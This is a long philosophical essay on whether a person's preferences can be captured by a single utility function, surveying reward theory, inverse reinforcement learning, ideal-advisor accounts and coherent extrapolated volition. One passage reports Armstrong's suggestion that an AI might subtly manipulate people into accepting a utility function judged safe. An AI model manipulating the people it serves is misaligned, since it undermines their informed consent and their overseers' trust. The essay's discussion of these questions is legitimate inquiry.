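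Even if only Markov rewards are allowed, a reward can still be chosen after the fact to fit the behaviour. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal ones for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that keep to a list of permitted actions for each state. The proof gives a reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other, which is Dewey's construction in different notation. If each list has only one action, the unique optimum is the policy that always takes that action in that state, so any policy of this kind can be made optimal, even constant twitching. The condition does exclude some sensible goals. It excludes "always go in the same direction", because a policy that goes north in some places and east in others uses only permitted actions and would count as optimal too. It also excludes playing rock, paper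 and scissors with equal probability as the only optimal policy.

Rewards on states can represent the sandwich eater's preferences if the description of each state includes his lunch, so that "dinner after jam" and "dinner after peanut butter" are different states with different rewards. But a person may care about anything that has happened to her. If the state has to include all of it, each state becomes a history, and the function is as unrestricted as it was at the start.

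Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what separates the two cases. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If these satisfy the VNM axioms, there is always a reward that depends on the whole history, namely the amount by which each new step raises utility:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

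Suppose a peanut butter lunch has utility 1 by itself, a mixed day 4 and a monotonous day 2. After peanut butter at lunch, jam at dinner earns a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, and more peanut butter earns 2 − 1 = 1. The rewards add up to the right total for each day because each one is the change in utility from adding that meal.

For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and two possible continuations A and B. The axiom requires that

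u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t but not on the continuations. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but never reverse it. The sandwich eater breaks this rule, since he prefers jam at dinner after one lunch and peanut butter after the other. So would anyone who thinks that a second apology is worse than a first, or that a holiday is better after hard work than after another holiday. Nothing seems irrational about such preferences, and they fit the VNM axioms perfectly well if the outcomes are whole histories.

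Bowling and colleagues, like Shah, distinguish a person's goals from what she does to pursue them, so they do not think that Kahneman and Tversky's evidence of human irrationality counts against their result. But their theorem assumes preferences that obey the axioms, and they acknowledge that they presuppose goals that can be rationally expressed. Some ordinary goals violate independence even when the agent makes no error in pursuing them. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a task in which an agent must maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit.

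Suppose a taxi company wants its cars to be as fast as possible, provided that their average safety score is at least 0. A careful car has speed 1 and safety 0, and a reckless one has speed 3 and safety −1. The company prefers the careful car because the reckless one fails the safety requirement. Now mix each of them half and half with a very safe car that has speed 0 and safety 2. The careful mixture has average speed 0.5 and average safety 1. The reckless mixture has average speed 1.5 and average safety 0.5. Both meet the requirement, so the company now prefers the reckless mixture because it is faster. This violates independence. The company's managers can rank all such mixtures consistently and number them in order, but no utilities for the individual cars will produce those numbers as averages.

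## The objection that "true" and "best" are undefined

Shah's utility function contains only what was already in the ranking of action sequences, so it is right only if the ranking is right. Gloor objected in 2018 that Shah had not explained what would make the ranking right.

### Judgement calls

Gloor imagined producing the ranking himself. Much of the work would involve difficult judgement calls, and he would be nervous about making a mistake. But a mistake is a failure to meet a standard, so anyone who fears one is assuming that a standard exists.

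Suppose a woman has to rank a life in which she takes a job abroad against one in which she stays near her ageing father. She puts the job first and worries that she is wrong. If she fears that her father is more ill than he admits, a doctor can tell her. But she may worry that she gives her career too much weight, and to settle that she would need to know how much weight is right. Neither "true utility function" nor "the optimal actions for the best possible universe" specifies the right weight or how she could find it.

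Gloor thought both phrases suggested that there is a best mistake model, independent of our own judgement, and that we could learn more about it until we were confident that we had stopped making mistakes. He doubted that we would ever reach that confidence, and expected us always to be nervous about violating "a standard that we cannot properly describe".

He did not want to abandon the idea entirely. Psychologists had improved our thinking by discovering cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. He could imagine a similar discovery and wanted a concept that would keep people open to it. He suggested that "true" and "best" could perhaps be placeholders, like "magic reality fluid", Yudkowsky's joking name for something in probability theory that Yudkowsky admits he does not understand.

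### What Shah's answers settle

Shah agreed that he had been speaking normatively, not describing how people choose, so experiments cannot refute him. But he had introduced the ranking to persuade people who deny that a true utility function exists. If the ranking is about what is better, it can give them a utility function only if they first accept that some sequences are better than others. This is no obstacle for someone who objected only that people violate the VNM axioms, but someone who finds "true" obscure, as Gloor did, will find "better" obscure for the same reason.

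Shah also held that in principle there is some best way of making the judgement calls. Like his argument about action sequences, this assumes a ranking, in this case one of mistake models, with one model in first place. Ranking them would require further hard judgement calls, such as whether a model that treats the fear of regret as an error is better than one that treats it as a value. Two mistake models might also be like the careers in law and music, with neither better than the other. Shah can reply that he does not need to know which model is best, because he was only asking whether the right behaviour could be defined. But the best model can define the right behaviour only if "best" already has a meaning when applied to mistake models.

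His last reply was that the best model need not be independent of our own judgement. What counts as the woman's mistake could then depend on what she would accept as one, which removes the part that Gloor found most obscure. But the reply does not settle which of her judgements count. Shah and Gloor had agreed that a person's considered goals may depend on which arguments she encounters. If the woman could come to hold either of two sets of goals, her judgement may support two mistake models.

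### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Shah allowed his AI unlimited data about human behaviour, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved that an AI cannot work out the mistake model from behaviour alone.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The reward function represents what she wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and limitations. Together they form a mistake model, because they imply how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the machine already has her whole policy, so watching her more would add no information. It only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner.

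Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces her policy anyway. Suppose a man sets his alarm for six every evening so that he can go running, and every morning he switches it off and goes back to sleep. All of these explanations fit:

| How he plans | What he wants | What a machine would do to give him what he wants |
|---|---|---|
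| Well in the evening, badly in the morning | To go running | Get him out of bed |
| Perfectly | To do exactly what he does | Let him set the alarm and sleep |
| As badly as possible | To do anything except what he does | Make him do something else |
| The same way, whatever he wants | Nothing in particular | Anything at all |
| As in the first row, but for the opposite of what he wants | To avoid running | Make sure he never runs |

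The second row uses the reward constructed in Dewey's proof. The third row reverses the sign of that reward and uses a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward, so the behaviour is the same.

Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function. It leaves the function's scale and zero point open, but this is harmless and true of any utility function. Two reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, but watching an agent that behaves optimally in enough environments can tell them apart. Mindermann and Armstrong's ambiguity is worse because more environments need not help, since the man could be choosing as badly as possible in all of them.

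A machine that cannot rule out any reward function also has no safe choice of action. Suppose it must press one of two buttons for a man who values one at 1 and the other at −1, and it doesn't know which is which. If it presses the wrong button, he gets 2 less than he could have had. If it tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average, which is still 1 less. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general result that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

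### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given the shortest program for the first explanation in the table, one more instruction applies the planner to the reward function and yields the man's policy. A few more turn the policy into the second, third or fourth explanation. Reversing the signs of the original planner and reward also takes only a few instructions and yields the fifth. The shortest programs for the wrong explanations are therefore never much longer than the one for the right explanation.

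Mindermann and Armstrong also think that the right explanation is longer than the second, third and fourth. The policy records only what a person does, while a reasonable mistake model also implies the size of each of her errors. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A mistake model has to include the exact size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify what is rational where people disagree, as Slovic and Tversky's participants did over the Allais questions. The claim that the right explanation is longer is plausible, but Mindermann and Armstrong call it a conjecture. They could hardly prove it without a formal definition of a reasonable mistake model, and anyone who had one would have nearly solved the problem.

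The conjecture matters because small differences in program length can be decisive. A common rule halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the wrong explanations were always slightly longer, this rule could still favour the right one. But lengths depend on the programming language, as Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge. Finding the largest number in a list might take one instruction in one language but several in another, where finding the smallest takes one. The choice of programming language should not determine whether a machine helps the man to run or prevents him from running.

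### Assumptions about people

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that it cannot derive from observation. They regard this as a case of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. A preference for simplicity is too weak an assumption, and assuming that people act rationally apart from random slips is too strong, because it ignores their biases. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few modest assumptions between these two would be enough.

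People seem to have such assumptions already. We regularly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and we often agree. Almost anyone who knew the man with the alarm clock would choose the first explanation. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

This suggests that the best reply to their result is to give the machine the evidence and assumptions that people use. The man says he wants to run, he has bought running shoes, and at lunchtime he is annoyed with himself. All of this is still behaviour, so someone who plans as badly as possible could do it too. But if the machine assumes that people usually mean what they say about their goals, it will favour the first explanation. Dai's proposal to trust what people say about how they want to live was such an assumption. He did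 not believe it was entirely true even of himself, so a machine that relied on it would sometimes be wrong.

Shah has compared such assumptions to the assumption in science that the future will resemble the past. We cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow without it, but that doesn't make astronomy hopeless, so needing an assumption is not a fatal flaw. However, if the assumption about the sun were false, we might find out tomorrow. The man's behaviour can't show us which of the first and last explanations is wrong, because both make the same predictions for the rest of his life. If the machine adopts the wrong one and he protests, that explanation will have predicted the protest too.

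Someone who had heard Shah discuss the problem on a podcast suggested another way to choose. We attribute goals to people because this gives good rough predictions from little information. If you know that a woman wants to catch the 9.10 train, you can predict that she will run if she is late and look for a taxi if her bus does not come. The explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does doesn't help you predict anything until you know everything she does. Mindermann and Armstrong's machine is given her whole policy from the start, so this reason to prefer ordinary goals doesn't apply to it.

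This is a good reason to reject the second, third and fourth explanations when the machine does not know everything. It is a weaker reason to reject the fifth, which makes the same predictions after one extra step. Rough predictions also do not settle close decisions, such as how much sleep a run is worth. The person who made the suggestion was slightly pessimistic about extending it to a utility function over whole histories.

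### Learning preferences and biases together

Many methods for inferring what people want use a simple mistake model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β represents how rational the person is. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, 95 per cent. The model works well for random mistakes, but not for the man with the alarm clock. He switches it off every morning, so a machine with this model will infer that he would rather sleep.

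In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and three colleagues tried to learn the mistake model from data. They simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness in small grid worlds, then trained a neural network to model how these people chose their actions while also inferring their rewards. Without further assumptions, a machine that optimised the inferred rewards earned about zero on average, no better than one that optimised random rewards.

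The researchers then tried two assumptions. In one version, the network started out as a nearly perfect planner, so the learned planner was likely to stay that way. In the other, it received the true rewards for half of the tasks, so it could learn the biases from those before inferring the remaining rewards. Both versions did only a little better than methods that treated the simulated people as perfectly rational or as rational with random slips. Shah was surprised that knowing half of the rewards worked only slightly better on average than assuming near-perfect planning.

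The interview also shows that people with the same evidence can disagree about a mistake model. Shah said that a machine which sees a man eat cake should not conclude that he doesn't care about his health, because he may have given in to a short-term desire. Filan objected that people can care about their lifespan and still eat some cake, and that the machine would also see the man put on his seat belt. Shah replied that a machine which assumed perfect rationality would then infer that the man minds dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. No amount of further video of the man would settle whether eating the cake was a mistake.

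Even if a person has no biases, her choices alone do not show which of her wants and beliefs produced them. A traveller who leaves for the airport four hours early may dread missing her flight, or she may expect terrible traffic. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and computer scientists deal with this problem. If the traveller faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, ten numbers describe everything she does. By Rawat and Rust's count, it takes 211 numbers to describe her rewards, her beliefs and the weight she gives to the future.

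One way to answer the objection is to assume that we know what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. The inference relied on the reasonable assumption that the players wanted to win, and we have no comparable assumption for a whole life.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a state-dependent potential. Roughly, one can add points when the agent enters a situation and subtract them when it leaves. The same behaviour is optimal under all the resulting reward functions in that environment, so it makes little difference there which one a machine has.

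Biases reintroduce the more serious kind of uncertainty. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who learns by trial and error which option is best. Imagine a diner who remembers half of her good meals as bad. A restaurant where 80 per cent of meals are good seems to her to have 40 per cent, and one with 60 per cent seems to have 30. She will choose exactly as an unbiased diner would if the true figures were 40 and 30 per cent, provided that both start with the same beliefs and use the same learning rule. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two diners apart, however long they watch. An observer who also sees how the meals turn out can tell them apart.

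Experiments can reveal some other biases. A diner with confirmation bias reinterprets a bad meal as a good one if she expected it to be good. If an observer secretly makes her favourite restaurant serve bad meals, she will keep going back, while an unbiased diner will soon stop. In simulations, about 16 such meals were enough to distinguish the two types fairly reliably. The observer learns nothing from this test about a diner who overlooks good meals. Biechy and colleagues warn that so many bad meals would be far too disruptive for real users, and they think that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. In their model, each meal is definitely either good or not, so the diner is mistaken about what happened. The model does not cover someone who wonders whether she cares too much about food.

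Researchers can also ask for better evidence. Suppose a woman teaching a robot arm to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright and forgets the laptop underneath. With the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), she first demonstrates the task without guidance. The researchers then direct her attention to whatever those demonstrations left unclear, and assume that her new demonstrations reflect her wishes about it more accurately. This seems right for the laptop. But the method also assumes that her wishes are the same in both sets of demonstrations, and directing her attention to something can make her start to care about it.

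*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with language models that learn from people's judgements of which answer is better. It cites earlier work that made better inferences by modelling people's particular irrationalities than by assuming perfect rationality. It also criticises methods that give less weight to every judgement made in a situation that invites bias, because they discard the judgements of people who resisted the bias. But to keep those judgements, someone must already know which judgements are biased.

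### What could make one ranking correct

If behaviour does not set the standard, a moral realist can say that some lives are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them. The woman with the ageing father could then be wrong about her career even if no amount of thought would ever change her mind, so her fear of a mistake makes sense. But her behaviour would be only indirect evidence of what is best, and a machine might learn more about it from studying ethics than from studying her. Realism also seems implausible for small choices. It is hard to believe that she ought to drink tea if she would always like coffee more.

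Another view is that the person's own attitudes determine what counts as a mistake. On this view, a man who smokes but would rather not is making a mistake because he rejects the desire. Shah's last reply allows for this view, which fits Gloor's remark that he identifies with his considered life goals and not with everything his behaviour reveals. The view also makes some mistakes testable, since we can ask the smoker. But his answer may depend on when and how we ask. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that even the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

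Gloor hoped such effects would be limited in his own case. He thought that, as long as nobody was manipulating him, the order in which he met new arguments would rarely decide whether something he now considered very important stayed important. He expected the values he might end up with to cluster around his present ones, though he found it hard to say how firmly he should protect his goals against philosophical progress. If a person's possible future values clustered tightly, it would matter little which of them a machine used, but otherwise her attitudes would not determine a single ranking.

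Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks there is no single correct function to find. In a post urging his colleagues to talk less about "the human's utility function", he points out that people are made of atoms, which do not come with utility functions attached. We attribute preferences to people because this is a convenient way to model the world. Since there are several ways to model it, there are several ways to attribute preferences.

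Steiner worries that even if a researcher uses the phrase as a simplification and expects to fill in the details later, a system designed to find one hidden function will face problems that come from the assumption rather than from real people. He would rather discuss human values together with the process an AI uses to infer them, and try to make that process trustworthy.

A commenter objected that some function must describe people, because there is a definite answer to what a person would do in a room with a cat, just as there is for an electron in a field. Such a function would describe what people do, but someone replied that nobody wants an AI to conclude that people really want to obey the laws of physics. A complete physical prediction of the man reaching for the alarm clock would not settle whether he was making a mistake.

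Gloor has since written a series of essays defending moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. He also allows that a person's values may remain partly undefined even after suitable reflection. People who agree with him can still construct a utility function for that person. Armstrong later worked on a method for combining a person's preferences into a utility function, which he discussed in an interview with Lucas Perry. He aimed for an adequate function rather than a philosophically ideal one.

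Even if no single ranking were correct, some rankings would still be better than others. Any sensible model of a woman who enjoys her life ranks dying in a car crash below a dull holiday. But the model may not settle whether she should live abroad or near her father, and which life ranks first depends on questions like that.

### Whether a term needs a test

Gloor complained that he did not know how to "reduce or operationalize" Shah's terms. Reducing a term means explaining in other words what it means for the term to apply, and operationalizing it means giving a test for whether it applies. In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosophers of the Vienna Circle held that a statement about the world has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. On that view, an untestable claim about the best ranking would be meaningless.

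Few philosophers still accept such a strict rule. Nobody can find out whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his fifth birthday, but we know what it would mean if he had. People also used thermometers long before anyone could explain what temperature is. So a term can be meaningful if it has either an explanation or a test. Gloor's objection is serious because "the best mistake model" seems to have neither.

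It does have tests for some comparisons. If someone pays more for wine because her social security number ends in 90, and is embarrassed when she learns this, a model that treats the effect as an error is better than one that treats it as a value. The discovery of cognitive biases helped people find such errors before anyone had defined the best model, but they rejected the effect because they already believed that the number had nothing to do with the wine. Where people have no such belief, as with many of those who keep their Allais choices after hearing the argument against them, they can't tell whether they chose wrongly just by learning how they came to choose.

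"Better" is therefore often clear enough to use, but Shah's definition needs "best", which also requires settling the cases where these tests give no answer. A future discovery may settle them, or there may be nothing more to discover, and we can't learn which from the word "best".

Gloor's placeholder works well for people whose research does not depend on how "best" is defined. One contributor to the forum discussion *Don't use the phrase "human values"* deliberately uses a vague term for what an AI should aim at, because any specific proposal starts an argument about that proposal. They think the question is mostly not central to the technical problem of making a mind aim reliably at anything at all. Someone working on that problem can leave "best" undefined for now. But Shah was asking whether the right behaviour could be defined even in principle, and a placeholder leaves that definition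 unfinished.

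## Attempts to define the best ranking through idealised reflection

Philosophers have long tried to define what is best for a person as what she would choose under better conditions. The woman deciding between a job abroad and a life near her ageing father may be tired, badly informed or confused. On this definition, her best action sequence is the one she would put first if she were free of those faults and ranked every sequence open to her. This would provide the explanation of "best" that Gloor had found missing, and her mistakes would be whatever her improved self would advise against. Shah could also accept this definition, since he did not insist that the standard be independent of our own judgement.

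### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton proposed a well-known version in 1986. He imagines giving a person full knowledge of herself and her situation, and unlimited power to think about it, and asks what this improved woman would want her actual self to want, given the actual woman's circumstances. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that Railton designed the question this way to avoid a problem with asking what the improved woman would want for herself. She might have no wish to visit the foreign city before deciding, because she already knows what she would find there, yet a visit could do the actual woman a lot of good.

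Other philosophers chose different conditions. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly the fullest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), identified values with what we would want to want if we imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), asked what we would want our actual selves to do if we were fully rational.

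| | Improvement to the person | Question for the improved person |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | Full, vivid knowledge and no errors about how to get what she wants | What does she want her actual self to want? |
| Brandt | Repeated, vivid exposure to the facts | Which desires does she still have? |
| Lewis | The fullest possible acquaintance, in imagination, with the thing in question | Does she want to want it? |
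| Smith | No false beliefs, all relevant true ones, and desires that reasoning has made coherent | What does she want her actual self to do? |

Murphy (1999) notes that Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. If the woman's father has an illness that no doctor can yet detect, Railton's adviser knows about it, but the woman still doesn't after going through Brandt's therapy, so the two could easily give different answers about the job.

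Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and explained that they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives. Once the adviser knows what each life would be like, she is supposed to prefer one or find that several tie for best. Shah needs this result at the top of his ranking. But knowing everything about law and music doesn't guarantee that the adviser will prefer one or regard them as exactly equal. Smith comes closer to guaranteeing an answer because he also requires her desires to be coherent, but in doing so he has decided that she should give up a desire that doesn't fit the rest.

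*Ideal Decisions* (2005), an earlier post on the same blog, asks whether something is good for you because your ideal self would choose it, or whether your ideal self would choose it because it is good for you. If the second is true, your ideal self only detects what is best, as a doctor detects an illness without causing it, and we still need to know what makes it best. If the first is true, her choice defines "best", but then we can't select the ideal conditions by checking which ones lead to the right answer, because there is no right answer until we have selected them.

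### Whether one adviser could know every life

To rank law and music, the adviser needs to know what forty years of each would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asked how she could find out. She could read reports, but some things about a life seem impossible to grasp without living it. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect the later ones. A music student who remembers a career in law is no longer the young woman whose life she is meant to sample. We could erase her memory before each new life and restore all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that someone who suddenly remembered so many lives would judge them reliably.

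Rosati objects that the adviser's judgement of a life depends on her character. A cautious woman and a bold one would experience a move abroad differently. If the adviser keeps one character throughout, she will misjudge lives that would have given her another. If she takes on the character that goes with each life, whoever compares the lives at the end must still have a character, and it may affect the comparison, since the lawyer may find the orchestra frivolous and the clarinettist may find the law dull.

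A defender could reply that people make smaller comparisons like this all the time. A man of fifty can remember how much his band mattered to him at nineteen and compare that with how much his children matter to him now. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can compare such lives at all. But the man is judging at fifty, and at nineteen he might have judged differently. One could instead have a separate adviser for each life and combine their opinions, but that requires a rule for combining them.

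Sobel also worried that the adviser might know so much that she would regard an ordinary life as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and wish her actual self dead. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser can't reasonably want you to want something unless you could come to want it rationally, so her advice is limited by what she could reliably explain to you. This keeps her closer to the person she advises, but makes the ranking depend on how much she can explain as well as on the facts.

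The way someone learns a fact also affects what they want. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask whether he would prefer the job after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the job means driving for forty minutes each way, which adds up to 300 hours over 225 working days a year. The professor might accept forty minutes but be appalled by 300 hours, and a film of the traffic might put him off more than either figure. Velleman argued that we can respond differently to the same facts depending on how we represent them, so the facts alone do not determine what a fully informed person would want.

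Brandt wanted the professor to represent the facts as vividly as possible, but vivid pictures of the traffic and the beach would sway him in opposite directions. Showing him every way of presenting the move avoids having to choose one, but doesn't settle how long he should look at each or which he should see last.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky uses the term "volition" for what Fred wants in this deeper sense. The AI would work it out from a model of Fred's mind and facts Fred does not know, such as which box contains the diamond.

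For harder questions, the AI would have to change Fred much more. Yudkowsky's definition refers to what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had also grown up further together. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but he actually hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Most people would agree, but the wish to kill and the wish to be free of hatred are both Fred's, so someone has to decide that the second should overrule the first.

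Yudkowsky expected the results to be messy, and he suggested three provisional measures of the mess:

- Spread is how unpredictable a volition is. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can predict it better than that, there is spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would refuse a banana that he was given, but complain if he was given none.
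- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now.

The AI should act where people's volitions strongly agree and leave options open where they diverge. The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not make them fill their lives with cheesecake. If the volitions are too chaotic to work out, the AI should wait, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

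Yudkowsky's proposal therefore doesn't require a complete ranking. Where the woman's possible future selves disagree about the job abroad, the AI would leave the decision to her. This makes the proposal more plausible than Shah's claim, but the proposal cannot support that claim.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. If we taught the hunter everything the scientist knows, he might come to share her interests, but it is hard to see why they should count as what he wants now. Yudkowsky himself had raised a similar worry with the example of Fred, who comes from a people who have never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could specify how an AI should behave, and different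 possible versions of him would probably specify different AIs.

The claim is easier to defend for one person than for all of humanity. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* defines a version for individuals, in which a person's values would converge to some utility function if she had enough time and resources to reflect. One participant in the discussion thought that the arguments for expected utility gave some reason to expect such values to be coherent, though those arguments do not determine which of her conflicting wishes she should keep. Another participant wanted an AI to put his children before chocolate, even though his desire for chocolate is more consistent. He is sometimes so annoyed with his children that he doesn't want them around. He did not know how to turn this priority into a general rule.

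### Learning first how a person wants to reflect

Dai's two-stage proposal in the 2018 thread lets the person choose the ideal conditions. Dai imagined that in the first stage the woman might ask for a safe place to think and talk to other people while she works out her values. She might also ask the AI to help and protect her, and for nothing else to try hard to influence her. From this the AI calculates which future lives she would prefer, with a probability for each, and the second stage uses only those lives.

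This is less presumptuous than giving her a philosopher's list of improvements, and the question in the first stage is much smaller than the one in the second. But if she ends up preferring the job abroad in half of those lives and staying near her father in the other half, the second stage produces two utility functions. Dai's short outline has no rule for choosing between them, and it also relies on her present judgement about how to reflect.

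He suggested instead building an AI that is very good at philosophy, including at understanding what our confused questions mean, and asking it, "What is my utility function?" That would save the woman a lot of trouble, but the AI's builders would have to know what good philosophy is, and the question might not have an answer.

### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to prove that behaviour alone does not reveal people's preferences, published an agenda in 2019 for inferring them despite this result. The Future of Life Institute (2019) says it leaves most of the inference to the AI, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining preferences.

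Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her mind between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The earlier proof doesn't apply to them because they are part of her thinking and not just her behaviour. He acknowledges that counting them as her preferences is itself a normative assumption. The AI finds comparisons she has not yet made by considering how she would answer hypothetical questions, which should be brief enough not to sway her.

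The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations she has never considered, and adds them up according to their strength. Suppose that interesting work and prestige each count for 3 points in favour of the job abroad, while her father counts for 5 points in favour of staying. The job wins by 6 to 5. But she also wishes she cared less about prestige, which is a preference about her preferences. If this wish halves the weight of prestige, the job gets only 4.5 points and staying wins. If it reduces the weight by a quarter, the job gets 5.25 and still wins.

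Armstrong wants the person's own strength of feeling, and her views on how to combine her preferences, to determine such effects as far as possible. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure as working down from the highest level of preferences about preferences, and updating the method after each level. However, Armstrong has to supply the procedure's initial method. He also left unsolved the cases where a preference refers to itself. For example, "Simple preferences should count for less" is a simple preference, so it reduces its own weight.

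The method produces a single utility function, and so a complete ranking, but only because it converts partial preferences into comparisons of all possible universes. Dai doubted that this conversion was possible with current techniques. He values positive conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, which he considered a very hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve this problem, but he thought it belonged to an earlier step, which connects a person's concepts to the world.

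Armstrong also limits how far arguments can change the result. If someone wants to adopt any view for which she hears a convincing argument, he honours that wish only when a short argument would be enough, because a long one could persuade her of almost anything. This is a sensible protection against manipulation, but it overrules someone who sincerely wants to follow long arguments. Armstrong accepts that a selfish person's function would be selfish. He hopes that the remaining choices in the method will matter little, and that any reasonable version would avoid disasters.

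He still expected people to resist the result, since they might well reject an account of their real preferences simply because it came from a machine. He thought it might help to involve people in constructing the function, or even to have the AI subtly manipulate them into accepting one already known to be safe. A reader asked why the AI should not just let people change the function. Someone who trusts people's considered judgement would agree with the reader, but the method would then have no final answer until people stopped changing their minds.

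### Which changes are improvements

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the assumption behind most of these proposals that a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable for her. He had been inclined to accept this view, which works well for simple mistakes. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness.

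Idealisation is also easy for a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular part of its code. We can make the robot cleverer and check that the instruction is still there, but we don't need to idealise it to learn its goal, since we can read the code. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such instruction, so we can't check whether a supposed improvement has preserved their values. On the view he examines, the values that count are whatever the improvement produces.

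Suppose you are an altruist, and a novel with no false statements or bad logic turns altruists into egoists. If you read it, you will think it opened your eyes, but if you don't, you will think it brainwashes people. It is unclear whether your ideal self should have read it. Full information seems to include knowing what the book is like, but you might reasonably distrust the person you would be after finishing it.

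The problem gets worse as the improvements get larger. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a version of its author with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light for reasons no ordinary person could understand. The giant brain tells the author that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and he does not know whether it has discovered something precious or gone mad. Philosophers who base a person's good on her desires usually want to avoid such cases because, as *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains, they think the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own.

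Full information might not settle everything, even for a less extreme adviser. People who appeal to such an adviser usually believe that facts can't tell us what to want for its own sake. If they are right, more facts will not tell the woman how to weigh her career against her father. Carlsmith also thinks the order in which she learns the facts may matter. Much of ordinary life works this way. You might fall in love with someone who admires the Stoics, start reading Seneca, and end up with values you would not have had if you had met someone else.

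### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose the woman can take the good job abroad, stay near her father, or take a dull job in a town where she knows nobody. Let d be how much better the good job seems to her than staying, so a positive d means that she prefers the job. At first d is 0. Two friends then give her arguments:

- A: Nobody owes a debt that she never agreed to, and you never agreed to look after your father in return for your upbringing.
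- B: The people who brought us up have a claim on us whether or not we agreed to it.

Either argument would change d by 4 if she heard it with an open mind. But the first one she hears gives her an answer to the second, which then changes d by only 2.

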